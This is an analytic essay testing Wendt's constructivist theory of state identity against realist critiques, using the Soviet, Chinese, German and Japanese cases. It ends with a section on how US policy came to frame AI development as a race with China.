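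Gorbachev's dealings with West Germany and Japan suggest that trust, as well as money, may have shaped his decisions. Both countries were rich, and both wanted something from Moscow. He accepted German unification and received substantial West German credits and payments. Japan wanted back four islands that Soviet troops had occupied in 1945, but he did not hand them over when he visited Tokyo in April 1991. He needed money in both cases, so that need alone does not explain the difference. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg, 1999) presents the Cold War's end as a gradual growth of trust, and by 1990 Gorbachev was much closer to the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, than to any Japanese leader. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because by 1991 he was also much weaker at home, and giving up territory might have forced him from office.

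The timing of the Soviet change is a problem for Wendt's own theory. If states come to see themselves as important others see them, the early 1980s should have made the Soviet Union more hostile, since its chief rival, the United States, was calling it evil and arming against it. Yet the new ideas were gaining ground then. Some of them came from abroad. The phrase "common security" was the title of a 1982 report by an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, and Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on American affairs, was a member. This is evidence that contact with foreigners can change how officials think, but it doesn't show that American treatment of the Soviet Union changed what the Soviet Union wanted, as Wendt's theory of reflected appraisals requires.

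The theory does better at explaining what happened after 1985, when Gorbachev treated Western governments as partners and they increasingly behaved like partners. But Reagan may have wanted the same things in 1988 as in 1981 and only changed his mind about the man he was dealing with. That would be a simpler explanation of the American side, and Kydd's model covers this kind of learning.

The best explanation probably combines these factors. Decline explains why Soviet leaders were looking for a new policy, and costly signals explain why the Americans came to believe in it. New ideas about the Soviet role help explain the policy's form and why it went so much further than the budget required. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, likewise concludes that any persuasive explanation must include both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them. The case gives less support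 to the stronger claim that the superpowers' treatment of each other changed their aims.

Later events don't settle the matter. Russia grew richer after 2000 and became more hostile to the West, as one would expect from the argument from decline. A constructivist can reply that the West did not reward the new role enough, and many Russians point to NATO's expansion. But the Soviet Union, which had begun to change its role, ceased to exist in December 1991, and different people soon governed in Moscow.

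### China in arms control and security institutions

The Soviet case involves one exceptional leader and a collapsing state. In *Social States* (2008), Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston looked for less dramatic change in how Chinese officials behaved in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, while China was growing stronger. He asked whether taking part in these institutions made China more cooperative even without rewards or threats, and he distinguished three processes by which this might happen.

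Mimicking is copying what everyone else does to cope with an unfamiliar setting. In 1980 China joined the Conference on Disarmament, the main forum for negotiating arms control treaties, with hardly any specialists in the subject. To take part, it had to send a permanent delegation, write working papers and learn the vocabulary. Over time it built up a community of arms control experts in its foreign ministry, armed forces and nuclear weapons laboratories, and in 1997 the foreign ministry opened an arms control department. Copying thus created a group of people in Beijing with a professional interest in arms control, although it does not change what a state wants.

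Social influence works through praise and shame. A state conforms because it values its standing in a group, even if it privately disagrees. Johnston's main example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in September 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so a ban threatened to freeze China in an inferior position while it was still modernising its warheads. During the negotiations, China dropped its demand to be allowed "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Chinese officials told Johnston that it would have been very hard to stand outside a treaty with so much international support, and they worried about China's image as a responsible major power.

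Persuasion is the only one of the three that changes what officials believe or want, so it comes closest to the complex learning in Wendt's theory. Johnston's evidence for it comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that South-East Asian governments launched in 1994. Chinese officials were wary at first and feared that other members would gang up on them, especially over the South China Sea. Within a few years some were speaking of "mutual security" and "common security", and in March 1997 China co-hosted one of the forum's meetings on confidence-building measures. The change was clearest among the foreign ministry officials who dealt with the forum directly, who later argued for multilateral diplomacy inside their government.

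Johnston tried to rule out material incentives mainly through his choice of cases. The forum worked by consensus and could not punish anyone. In the test-ban negotiations, he found no sign that other governments had bought China's signature or threatened sanctions to get it. He also looked for cooperation that might limit China's relative power, since a state that cared only about power should have avoided it. The three processes also predict different behaviour. A state that responds to social pressure should give way when many others are watching and it risks being isolated. A persuaded official should keep the new view without an audience, so Johnston compared public statements with interviews and with what officials wrote for one another.

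This is a much better test of the causal claim than most constructivist work offers, but it excludes only the known incentives. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, China was isolated and badly wanted foreign trade and investment. A good reputation would help it attract both, even if no one offered them in return for joining the test-ban treaty. China's rise was also alarming its neighbours, and a government that expected to be much stronger in twenty years had good reason to keep them calm in the meantime. Rush Doshi makes a version of this argument in *The Long Game* (2021). Drawing on Communist Party texts, he holds that China joined Asia's regional organisations, including the ASEAN Regional Forum, to reassure its neighbours and to hinder American efforts to build a regional order.

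The two accounts may describe different people. Leaders could have approved of the forum for strategic reasons while the diplomats they sent there came to believe in it. Johnston's evidence of persuasion concerns a fairly small group of officials, whose influence on national policy depended on whether their superiors found their advice useful.

China's record since 2000 is mixed. It built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and in 2016 it rejected an international tribunal's ruling against its claims there. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. We would not expect this from a state that had adopted common security as its own aim. But Johnston argued in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013) that American commentators had exaggerated the change in Chinese diplomacy around 2010,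 although he made an exception for the South China Sea. In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), he argued that there is no single international order for China to accept or reject, and that China supports some sets of rules much more than others.

The test-ban treaty may be the best guide to what lasted. China, like the United States, signed it but did not ratify it. In 1996 China announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which it says it still observes, but it has expanded its arsenal in ways the treaty does not forbid. A state that had complied mainly to protect its image would probably behave in much the same way.

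## Objections from uncertainty and from domestic politics

Some Chinese diplomats may have come to believe in common security during the 1990s, but foreign governments could not be sure of this, or of what the next generation of officials would believe. *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (Copeland 2000), a realist review of Wendt's 1999 book, argues that such doubts can make states compete even if all of them want only safety.

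Other critics think a state's aims come mainly from its own politics, which foreigners can do little to influence. If they are right, this also strengthens Copeland's objection.

### Why uncertainty might be enough

Wendt had argued that an anarchy of satisfied states should be fairly peaceful, so Waltz could explain frequent conflict only by tacitly assuming that some states want conquest. Copeland replies that conflict can be frequent even if no state wants conquest.

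1. A government cannot observe what another state wants, so it has to infer this from what the other state does.
2. An aggressor gains by looking peaceful, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly aims. Copeland complains that Wendt does not deal with deception.
3. Even a state that really is peaceful may turn aggressive later, after it has become stronger.
4. A state that has let its relative power decline may then be unable to defend itself.
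5. States that want only security therefore watch the balance of power closely, and may compete or even fight to avoid falling behind.

Kydd's costly signals offer some protection against deception but none against a later change of aims. Americans could learn something from the INF Treaty about what Gorbachev wanted in 1987, but nothing about what a Russian president would want twenty years later.

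In *The Origins of Major War*, also published in 2000, Copeland argued that German leaders brought about the First World War because they expected Russia to overtake them within a few years. Historians still dispute how deliberate this was, but the fear is well documented.

Copeland also uses Wendt's degrees of internalisation against him. At the lower degrees, a state cooperates only out of fear or self-interest, for reasons that other states do not share and may not know. He argues that realism remains a strong competitor to constructivism at these degrees, because realism starts from what states don't know about each other.

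### If states can change

Constructivists usually welcome the idea that identities can change, since it means that enemies can become friends. Copeland sees it as a reason for fear and an "ironic dilemma" for Wendt. He argues that a government that has identified a benign neighbour can never relax completely if that neighbour's identity might change. Constructivism therefore makes the future less predictable than game theory does, since game theorists treat a state's type as fixed.

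Copeland has in mind changes that begin inside a state, perhaps through an election or a coup, and that foreign diplomacy can do little to prevent. Legro (2009), in *The Plasticity of Identity under Anarchy*, finds that national identities usually endure but that leaders occasionally alter them dramatically. The long periods of stability are reassuring, but a neighbour may get little warning of a sudden break, even after decades of good behaviour.

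Some invented numbers show why the source of change matters. Suppose that country A is certain that country B is friendly today, and expects B to overtake it in twenty years. Each year a friendly B has a 3 percent chance of turning hostile, and a hostile B has a 3 percent chance of turning friendly. If *t* is the probability that B is friendly, then

next year's *t* = 0.97 × *t* + 0.03 × (1 − *t*)

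After twenty years, *t* has fallen from 1 to about 0.65. In Kydd's game, cooperation was worth the risk only if trust was at least one half, so A could still cooperate, but with a much smaller margin.

The same calculation also gives A a reason to be patient. If B is hostile today, it has about a 35 percent chance of being friendly in twenty years, whereas if its type were fixed, it would have no chance. Because B can change, A has more reason to insure against a friendly B turning hostile, but less reason to start a preventive war against a hostile B.

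Now suppose A's conduct affects how likely a friendly B is to turn hostile, while a hostile B's chance of turning friendly stays at 3 percent a year.

| Yearly chance that a friendly B turns hostile | Chance that B is friendly after twenty years |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 86 percent |
| 3 percent | 65 percent |
| 6 percent | 43 percent |

If A's precautions raise the yearly chance that B changes for the worse from 3 to 6 percent, A can no longer trust B enough for cooperation to make sense, and A has helped create the danger it feared. But if B changes only for domestic reasons, the chance stays at 3 percent whatever A does, and A's precautions cost it only money. The disagreement between Copeland and Wendt therefore depends heavily on how much one state can influence another's politics, which we can't infer from anarchy or uncertainty.

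Keeley, in *To the Pacific?*, a review of the volume of critiques, sees an irony in Copeland's position too. Copeland stresses uncertainty about intentions, which raises the question of how states form them, and he turns to liberal and constructivist theories of domestic politics. Keeley concludes that anarchy still cannot explain as much as realists want it to.

### The exchange with Mearsheimer

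Wendt had already answered a version of this objection. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95), the realist John Mearsheimer attacked constructivists along with several other schools, and Wendt replied in the same journal. Wendt accepted all five of Mearsheimer's assumptions: world politics is anarchic, and states have some offensive capability, cannot be completely certain of each other's intentions, want to survive, and act rationally. But he argued that "possibility is not probability", so these assumptions do not imply a world of fear.

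Wendt's evidence was that much of the world is at peace for reasons that power does not seem to explain. He asked why weak states were not disappearing everywhere, and whether anyone believed that a balance of power kept the peace between Norway and Sweden, the United States and Canada, or Nigeria and Benin. Mearsheimer had allowed that some states are especially friendly for historical or ideological reasons. Wendt thought this conceded the main point, since realists were supposed to explain world politics without appealing to such relationships.

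These examples are good evidence against the view that uncertainty always produces rivalry, but weaker evidence against Copeland, who is most concerned with states that expect to lose relative power. The United States overtook Britain in the decades around 1900, yet Britain responded by settling its disputes with the Americans and withdrawing its last garrisons from Canada by 1906. Realists can point out that Germany was closer and was building a large navy. But Britain still had to judge which of the two rising powers it could tolerate. Distance must have influenced that judgment, and a sense of kinship probably did too. In 1896 Arthur Balfour, a future prime minister, compared the horror of a war with the United States to that of a civil war.

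The distinction between possibility and probability also leaves two problems. First, a government that carefully weighs probabilities may still arm, because higher stakes lower the suspicion needed to justify arming, as in the button game.

Second, estimates based on a state's current behavior may be poor guides to the distant future. In a footnote, Wendt defended constructivists' lack of predictions by arguing that the future depends on what people do with the structures they have made. That is reasonable for a scholar, but a government deciding whether to build submarines that will serve for thirty years has to make some prediction. Mearsheimer had already noted that, on his critics' own premises, a fascist way of thinking more violent than realism might become dominant.

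Wendt's remarks about responsibility seem more useful here. He wrote that whether leaders can risk departing from power politics depends on how much "slack" their situation gives them, and he agreed with Mearsheimer that nuclear weapons had given Gorbachev a margin of safety. A state that nobody can conquer can survive misjudging its neighbours. Some of the slack in this example comes from weapons, and realists can explain that part.

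But governments can use slack in different ways. Wendt argued that another Soviet leader might have responded to decline more aggressively, and he criticised neorealists for writing as if it made no difference whether Brezhnev, Gorbachev or the nationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky was in charge. This is a strong point against a theory based only on power, but it also implies that the end of the Cold War depended on who governed in Moscow, which was largely a matter of Soviet domestic politics.

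### Misplaced certainty

In *Knowing the Unknown Unknowns* (2011), Jennifer Mitzen and the realist Randall Schweller question whether uncertainty is the main problem. They argue that scholars have neglected "misplaced certainty", in which leaders feel sure, without good grounds, that they know another state's intentions or capabilities, and stay sure when the evidence turns against them. A government that is sure of its rival's hostility lacks an unsure government's reasons to keep gathering evidence and avoid irreversible steps, so its mistakes are more likely to end in war.

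The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a familiar case of such confidence, although it concerned weapons more than intentions. The American and British governments were sure that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and remained sure when United Nations inspectors failed to find any. Wayne and colleagues found that groups revise their estimates of an adversary less than individuals do, which also fits the argument.

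It is harder to show that certainty causes more conflict than uncertainty does. We tend to examine leaders' confidence after a war has begun, and we call it misplaced because we know the outcome. A fair test would also count leaders who were just as sure of a rival's hostility but never fought, and leaders who were wrongly sure of peace. Stalin, for example, dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack in the spring of 1941, and he would have been better off if he had been less certain.

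Uncertainty and misplaced certainty may also matter at different stages. Uncertainty about the future is enough to explain why states keep armies and watch each other's growth, but starting a war usually takes more conviction. By December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, had turned his worry about what Russia might do into a belief that war was unavoidable, and he told the Kaiser so, adding that the sooner it came the better.

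Rosato would probably answer that if leaders are so often wrongly certain, they should doubt more. In his 2015 article, he argued that if China keeps growing, the United States and China cannot be confident enough of each other's intentions to avoid competing for security. On his view, good treatment might improve a rival's aims, but nobody could be sure enough of this to rely on it.

### What Wendt left out

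Wendt deliberately left domestic politics out of his theory because he thought a theory of how states shape each other has to start with states that already exist. He therefore distinguished a state's role identities from its "corporate identity", which makes it a distinct body with its own institutions, territory and people. He thought that what makes Germany "Germany" depends mainly on Germans, and he treated it as settled before Germany interacts with other states. According to Keeley, Wendt later called a related part of his theory a "place-holder" and said it did not rule out studying how states acquire their identities internally.

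Smith (2000), in *Wendt's world*, objects that this puts the making of state identity outside politics and leaves citizens little room to argue about what their country is. He also doubts that the theory can explain change, since it assumes that states start with stable identities and are then influenced mostly by the system. Wendt offers an account of change based on Gorbachev's New Thinking, but its first step, the collapse of agreement on Lenin's theory, took place mostly inside the Soviet Union.

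In *Endogenizing Corporate Identities* (2003), Lars-Erik Cederman and Christopher Daase make a more ambitious criticism. They warn constructivists against "premature ontological closure", which means deciding too early what kinds of actors exist. Drawing on Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who studied how people form groups, they want a theory that covers nations and ethnic groups as well as states, and that also explains how actors come into being, dissolve and change their boundaries.

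The break-up of Yugoslavia illustrates a limitation of Wendt's simplification. The wars there in the 1990s were partly about which states should exist and who belonged to them. A model that begins with Ego and Alter takes the answers to those questions as given.

Every theory leaves something out, and Wendt's defence would be adequate if domestic politics only added detail. But if domestic politics regularly determines how a country responds to foreign treatment, the same treatment will have different effects in different countries, and the theory will not let us predict the effect in each.

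### How Germany came to send troops abroad

In *Constructivism and identity*, Zehfuss (2001) tests the theory on a case that seems to suit it well. Until 1990 West Germany used its army only for defence, and most Germans believed that their constitution allowed nothing else. Then its allies began to treat it as a country that sent troops abroad. In August 1990 the United States asked it to send minesweepers to the eastern Mediterranean to protect the Suez Canal. Germany refused on constitutional grounds but sent ships to relieve American vessels inside NATO's area.

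More requests followed, and Germany gradually gave way. In 1992 it sent medical personnel to a United Nations operation in Cambodia. Its ships helped to monitor the embargo on the former Yugoslavia, though at first they could not stop and search other vessels. The defence ministry reorganised the army for missions abroad, and in 1994 the constitutional court removed most of the legal obstacles to them. In 1999 German forces took part in NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. This looks like successful altercasting, with Germany accepting the role its partners offered.

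Zehfuss then examines the debate among Germans. After 1945 they had drawn two lessons from the Nazi period, "never again war" and "never again dictatorship", which seemed to support each other for decades until the Bosnian war brought them into conflict. In 1995 Joschka Fischer, a leader of the pacifist Green party, told his colleagues that preventing another Auschwitz might require war. That June the foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, reminded parliament that Allied armies had freed the Germans from Hitler, and argued that Germany's history obliged it to help others. Opponents used the same history to argue that German soldiers should stay at home.

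The allies' requests raised the question, but the answer depended on which lesson Germans gave priority to. Wendt's theory does little to explain that choice. He is mainly interested in whether a state includes others in its sense of "we", but Zehfuss points out that both lessons showed concern for other people.

She herself goes further, arguing that Wendt needs identities to be constructed, so that anarchy can change, but also needs each state to have one definite identity at any time, so that identity can serve as a cause or an effect. She takes the German debates to suggest that states have no such definite identity, and she thinks adding domestic politics to the theory would not solve this problem.

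This seems too strong. A country can be divided about its identity and still lean one way, and researchers can track the balance of opinion as it shifts. Wagner, Baumann and Hellmann (2001) treat the same case as a model for studying how foreign policy and domestic structures affect each other, which would be hard to do if identity could never be a cause. Zehfuss has a better point when she asks how anyone could tell a change of identity from a change of behaviour, given that Wendt infers the first largely from the second. Germany's refusal to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, despite American pressure, makes the question more pressing. Germany may never have accepted the role Washington offered, or it may have accepted it only for wars that most Germans thought were justified.

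### Identities formed at home

Some constructivists accept the objection and start from domestic society. The best known is Ted Hopf, whose *Social Construction of International Politics* (2002) examines Moscow in 1955 and 1999. Hopf read newspapers, novels, memoirs and school textbooks from each year to learn how people there understood their own country. He asked only afterwards whether that understanding explained how Soviet and Russian leaders saw other states. The order matters because a researcher who begins with foreign policy can easily find an identity to match it.

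Hopf found that Soviet society became more tolerant of difference after Stalin died in 1953. Under Stalin, anyone who departed from the model of the ideal Soviet citizen was seen as a potential enemy, but by 1955 people could differ from it without being considered dangerous. Hopf argues that this made it easier for Soviet leaders to accept Yugoslavia as a socialist country, although it had rejected Moscow's leadership, and to see possible friends in countries like India. In a later book, *Reconstructing the Cold War* (2012), he suggests that this domestic change also helped to damage the Soviet Union's friendship with China, whose leaders stayed closer to Stalin's orthodoxy.

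This approach keeps the constructivist claim that identities shape interests but traces those identities mostly to domestic sources. It partly answers Copeland, since foreigners can read a country's novels and newspapers even when they can't read its war plans. They might notice a change in how a society sees itself before its foreign policy changes. But they could hardly have predicted from Soviet newspapers when Stalin would die, and official culture in a dictatorship may reveal little about what people believe.

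Hopf's evidence comes from two years in one capital, which is a narrow basis for a general theory. He also had to decide which texts mattered and what they meant, and another reader might have found other identities in them. His evidence doesn't rule out foreign influence either. Much of the Russian debate in 1999 was about whether Russia should resemble the West, so even a country's view of itself that forms at home can depend heavily on other countries.

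### What remains of the claim about interaction

If much of a state's hostility comes from its domestic politics, Wendt's mirroring principle cannot be the main explanation for it. A government that treats such a state as an enemy may be right about it.

These objections still allow the more limited claim that foreign governments can strengthen either a country's advocates of compromise or their opponents, even if nobody there changes their mind. This effect should be largest where the two groups are evenly matched. It should be small where one group securely controls the government, or where hostility serves a domestic purpose that foreigners can't affect, such as justifying a dictator's rule. Foreign conduct may also influence which country becomes the target, since a leader who needs an enemy usually has several to choose from.

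This claim is easier to test than Wendt's, because a researcher can look for politicians who cited a foreign insult and check whether doing so won them support. It also explains why the same policy might succeed with one rival and fail with another. But it implies that foreign governments have less influence than Wendt's theory suggests, and that their influence depends on political divisions they may not understand.

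Japan between the world wars shows how hard it is to separate the two sources of hostility. In 1924 the American Congress barred Japanese immigrants, which humiliated Japan's pro-Western politicians. Japan still cooperated with the United States and Britain for most of the decade, and in 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted new limits on the navy. Naval officers and nationalists accused him of surrendering to foreigners, and a nationalist shot him that November. In September 1931 army officers staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to invade Manchuria without their government's approval.

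The immigration law and the naval limits gave the nationalists real grievances to exploit. But the army's independence from civilian control came from Japan's own constitution, and the Depression did much to discredit the moderates. Better treatment in the 1920s might have strengthened the officers' opponents. Anything foreign governments said in 1931 would have been much less likely to stop the officers themselves.

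## How American policy came to describe AI as a race with China

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. In 2017 Americans encountered it mostly in headlines and speeches. By July 2025 the White House had put it in the title of its AI strategy. In the intervening years officials also tied policies to the framing, including military spending, trade restrictions and deregulation. Any account of how the framing affects China therefore has to consider these policies as well as the rhetoric.

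### American readings of China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, and the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match. That July, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The news site Axios reported the plan in *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) and quoted its goal for China to become "the world's premier artificial intelligence innovation center" by 2030.

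The goal is less clear in Chinese because the language has no articles and the word *zhuyao* can mean "primary" or "major". DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* translates it as "the world's primary AI innovation center", but "a major world centre" is also a possible reading. *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), from the Beijing news organisation Caixin Global, uses "a world leader". American analysts have often used "the" instead. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the American security company Recorded Future, still describes the ambition as becoming "the world leader" by 2030.

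The plan looks more threatening if its goal is translated as becoming the "primary" centre rather than a "major" one, because only one country can be the primary centre. But the plan is competitive under either translation, since it calls AI a new focus of international competition and seeks a "first-mover advantage". The translation doesn't seem to have decided anyone's politics either. Paul Triolo, one of the translators named in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), later became a severe critic of race framing.

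The American government had also published a strategic plan for AI research before China did, in October 2016, as Paul Scharre noted in the preface to Kania (2017), *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on the Chinese military's interest in AI. The Pentagon was already counting on AI to restore its military lead. Even so, the Chinese plan caused alarm. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, warned that the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. According to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), the remark startled Americans.

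Journalists had been describing AI as a competition for years. *Mainframes*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It found that the number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. Most writers used the frame to explain events, though a growing share used it to argue for a change of policy or criticised it. The Americans who most often used it to argue for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

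The researchers counted rivalries between companies and between any two countries, so their figures do not isolate the race with China. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the Chinese plan introduced the idea of AI as a contest, since people were already describing AI that way before the plan made China the opponent.

### The 2021 commission and the 2022 chip controls

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Schmidt became its chairman. In its final report in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States had to win the AI competition and that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu lists the commission's proposals: more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer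 ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

Some of the people who held these views soon worked in the White House. Lu, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces the later export controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House technology advisers. Several of them had worked at CSET at the same time. Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that the idea of governing AI through chips began among researchers who feared that anyone might misuse AI. He says their concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022.

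On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technical help. Earlier restrictions had targeted particular companies, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes, but these applied to a whole country. They came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so they were not a reaction to the excitement over chatbots. The department widened them in 2023 and 2024.

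### Securitisation and the chip controls

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The process has four steps:

1. Someone with enough authority to get a hearing speaks about the issue.
2. The speaker claims that it threatens the survival of something the audience values, such as the state.
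3. The audience accepts the claim. If it does not, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue.
4. The government takes measures that the ordinary rules of politics would have prevented or delayed.

The chip controls fit the first two steps fairly well. The speaker was Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Three weeks before the rules appeared, he dropped the earlier aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Commerce Department then named the threats, saying that China could use advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

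The audience that had to accept this claim is harder to identify. The department already had the legal power to restrict exports without a vote in Congress, but it needed cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Both governments adopted their own controls in 2023, but Triolo says they did so unwillingly, under American pressure. They may have complied without believing the claim.

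The measures were unusual in that the department put them into force within two weeks, before the public could comment, and applied them to some goods made outside the United States. But governments have controlled exports of military technology for generations, and these rules, which began as an emergency response, have become routine after four years.

The theory does not show whether the threat was real, because a justified warning would go through the same four steps. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications along with policy documents and finds serious reasons for treating AI as a security matter. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and governments are investing heavily in military AI. The paper also separates "AI race" and "AI competition", which can describe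 ordinary commerce, from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war", which present the other country as a threat. American officials have used "race" in both senses, sometimes in the same document.

### From reaching AGI first to "global dominance"

After ChatGPT's release, some officials began to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. They thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage. Lu quotes Axios reporters who concluded, after speaking privately with Biden's senior officials, that all the officials' decisions on AI were meant to keep the United States ahead of China.

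The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this reasoning furthest. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this recommendation as a sign of how firmly the race narrative had taken hold. The comparison is awkward for the commission because scientists pressed for the original Manhattan Project out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and the Allies discovered near the end of the war that Germany had never come close.

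President Trump's advisers kept the word "race" but disagreed with their predecessors about what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, said victory would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack". On this view, the United States wins by getting as many countries as possible to use its chips, models and standards.

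The Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state laws on AI, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" (International Intrigue, *Ready, set, code*). Trump declared that America had started the race and would win it (Whelan, *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development*). If America did start it, American officials cannot have adopted the language of a race simply in response to China.

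### Who promoted the framing

The main study of the framing's sponsors is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They traced how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Lu's article draws on this research and gives many examples:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
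- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies like facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".
- In its comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for letting companies train models on copyrighted work.

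These examples show that companies used the race framing and often stood to gain from it, but they are weaker evidence that the companies persuaded anyone. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), supporters said America would lose the AI arms race without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

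Companies have also drawn opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Lu grants that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded CSET and has close links with Anthropic, so critics of the race framing share a backer with some of its promoters.

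Speakers describe China differently depending on their purpose. Zuckerberg described it as a competitor with different rules that would overtake a more cautious America. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes an executive who warned Congress against adopting regulations like China's. Speakers thus used China to argue against regulation both because it might regulate less and because it regulated too much. The study finds a shared "AI nationalism" in the hearings, a belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests by building their products.

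The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, says race rhetoric has grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an "increasingly institutionalized position". Some laws now depend on it, as do joint projects between government and companies. This resembles Wendt's second degree of internalisation, in which people keep to an idea because it serves their interests. Government and companies might keep using the race framing even if they came to doubt it.

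### The case that the race is real

Supporters of the framing reply that Chinese policy and capabilities had already created the contest they describe. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute points to China's 2017 plan, its military's work on drone swarms and AI-assisted command, and its use of cameras and facial recognition to surveil Uighurs in Xinjiang. Williams (2025) writes that Xi Jinping himself has insisted on a new front of competition in innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which takes Chinese concerns about AI safety seriously, also found China's leaders acutely worried about falling further behind and "pushing hard to catch up".

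China also has the means to compete. Recorded Future estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, though it thought China unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030. Abiri, who opposes race framing, says the performance gap between the two countries' systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Some of the critics reviewed by He and Heeks had compared fears about Chinese AI to the imaginary "missile gap" of the Cold War, citing figures such as the 61 notable models the United States had produced to China's 15. That comparison looks weaker now. An article in American Affairs argues that before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, too many Americans wrongly thought China incapable of breakthroughs.

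Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most influential version of the argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, so that a lead of even a year or two could give a country overwhelming military superiority. He thought China could still catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States, or by stealing the laboratories' poorly protected secrets. He also believed a large lead would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken, while countries in a close race could not.

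Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached similar conclusions, although in 2017, as Triolo recalls, he had warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. In an essay on DeepSeek in January 2025, he argued that the most capable systems would soon require millions of chips. If China could get them, he argued, the two powers might be evenly matched, and China could put more of its effort into military uses. He said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

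Several of these people have financial interests in the outcome. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund that invests largely in chips, energy and data centres, and Amodei's company competes with Chinese ones. Their arguments could still be right, and chip controls have also cost American companies a lot of money.

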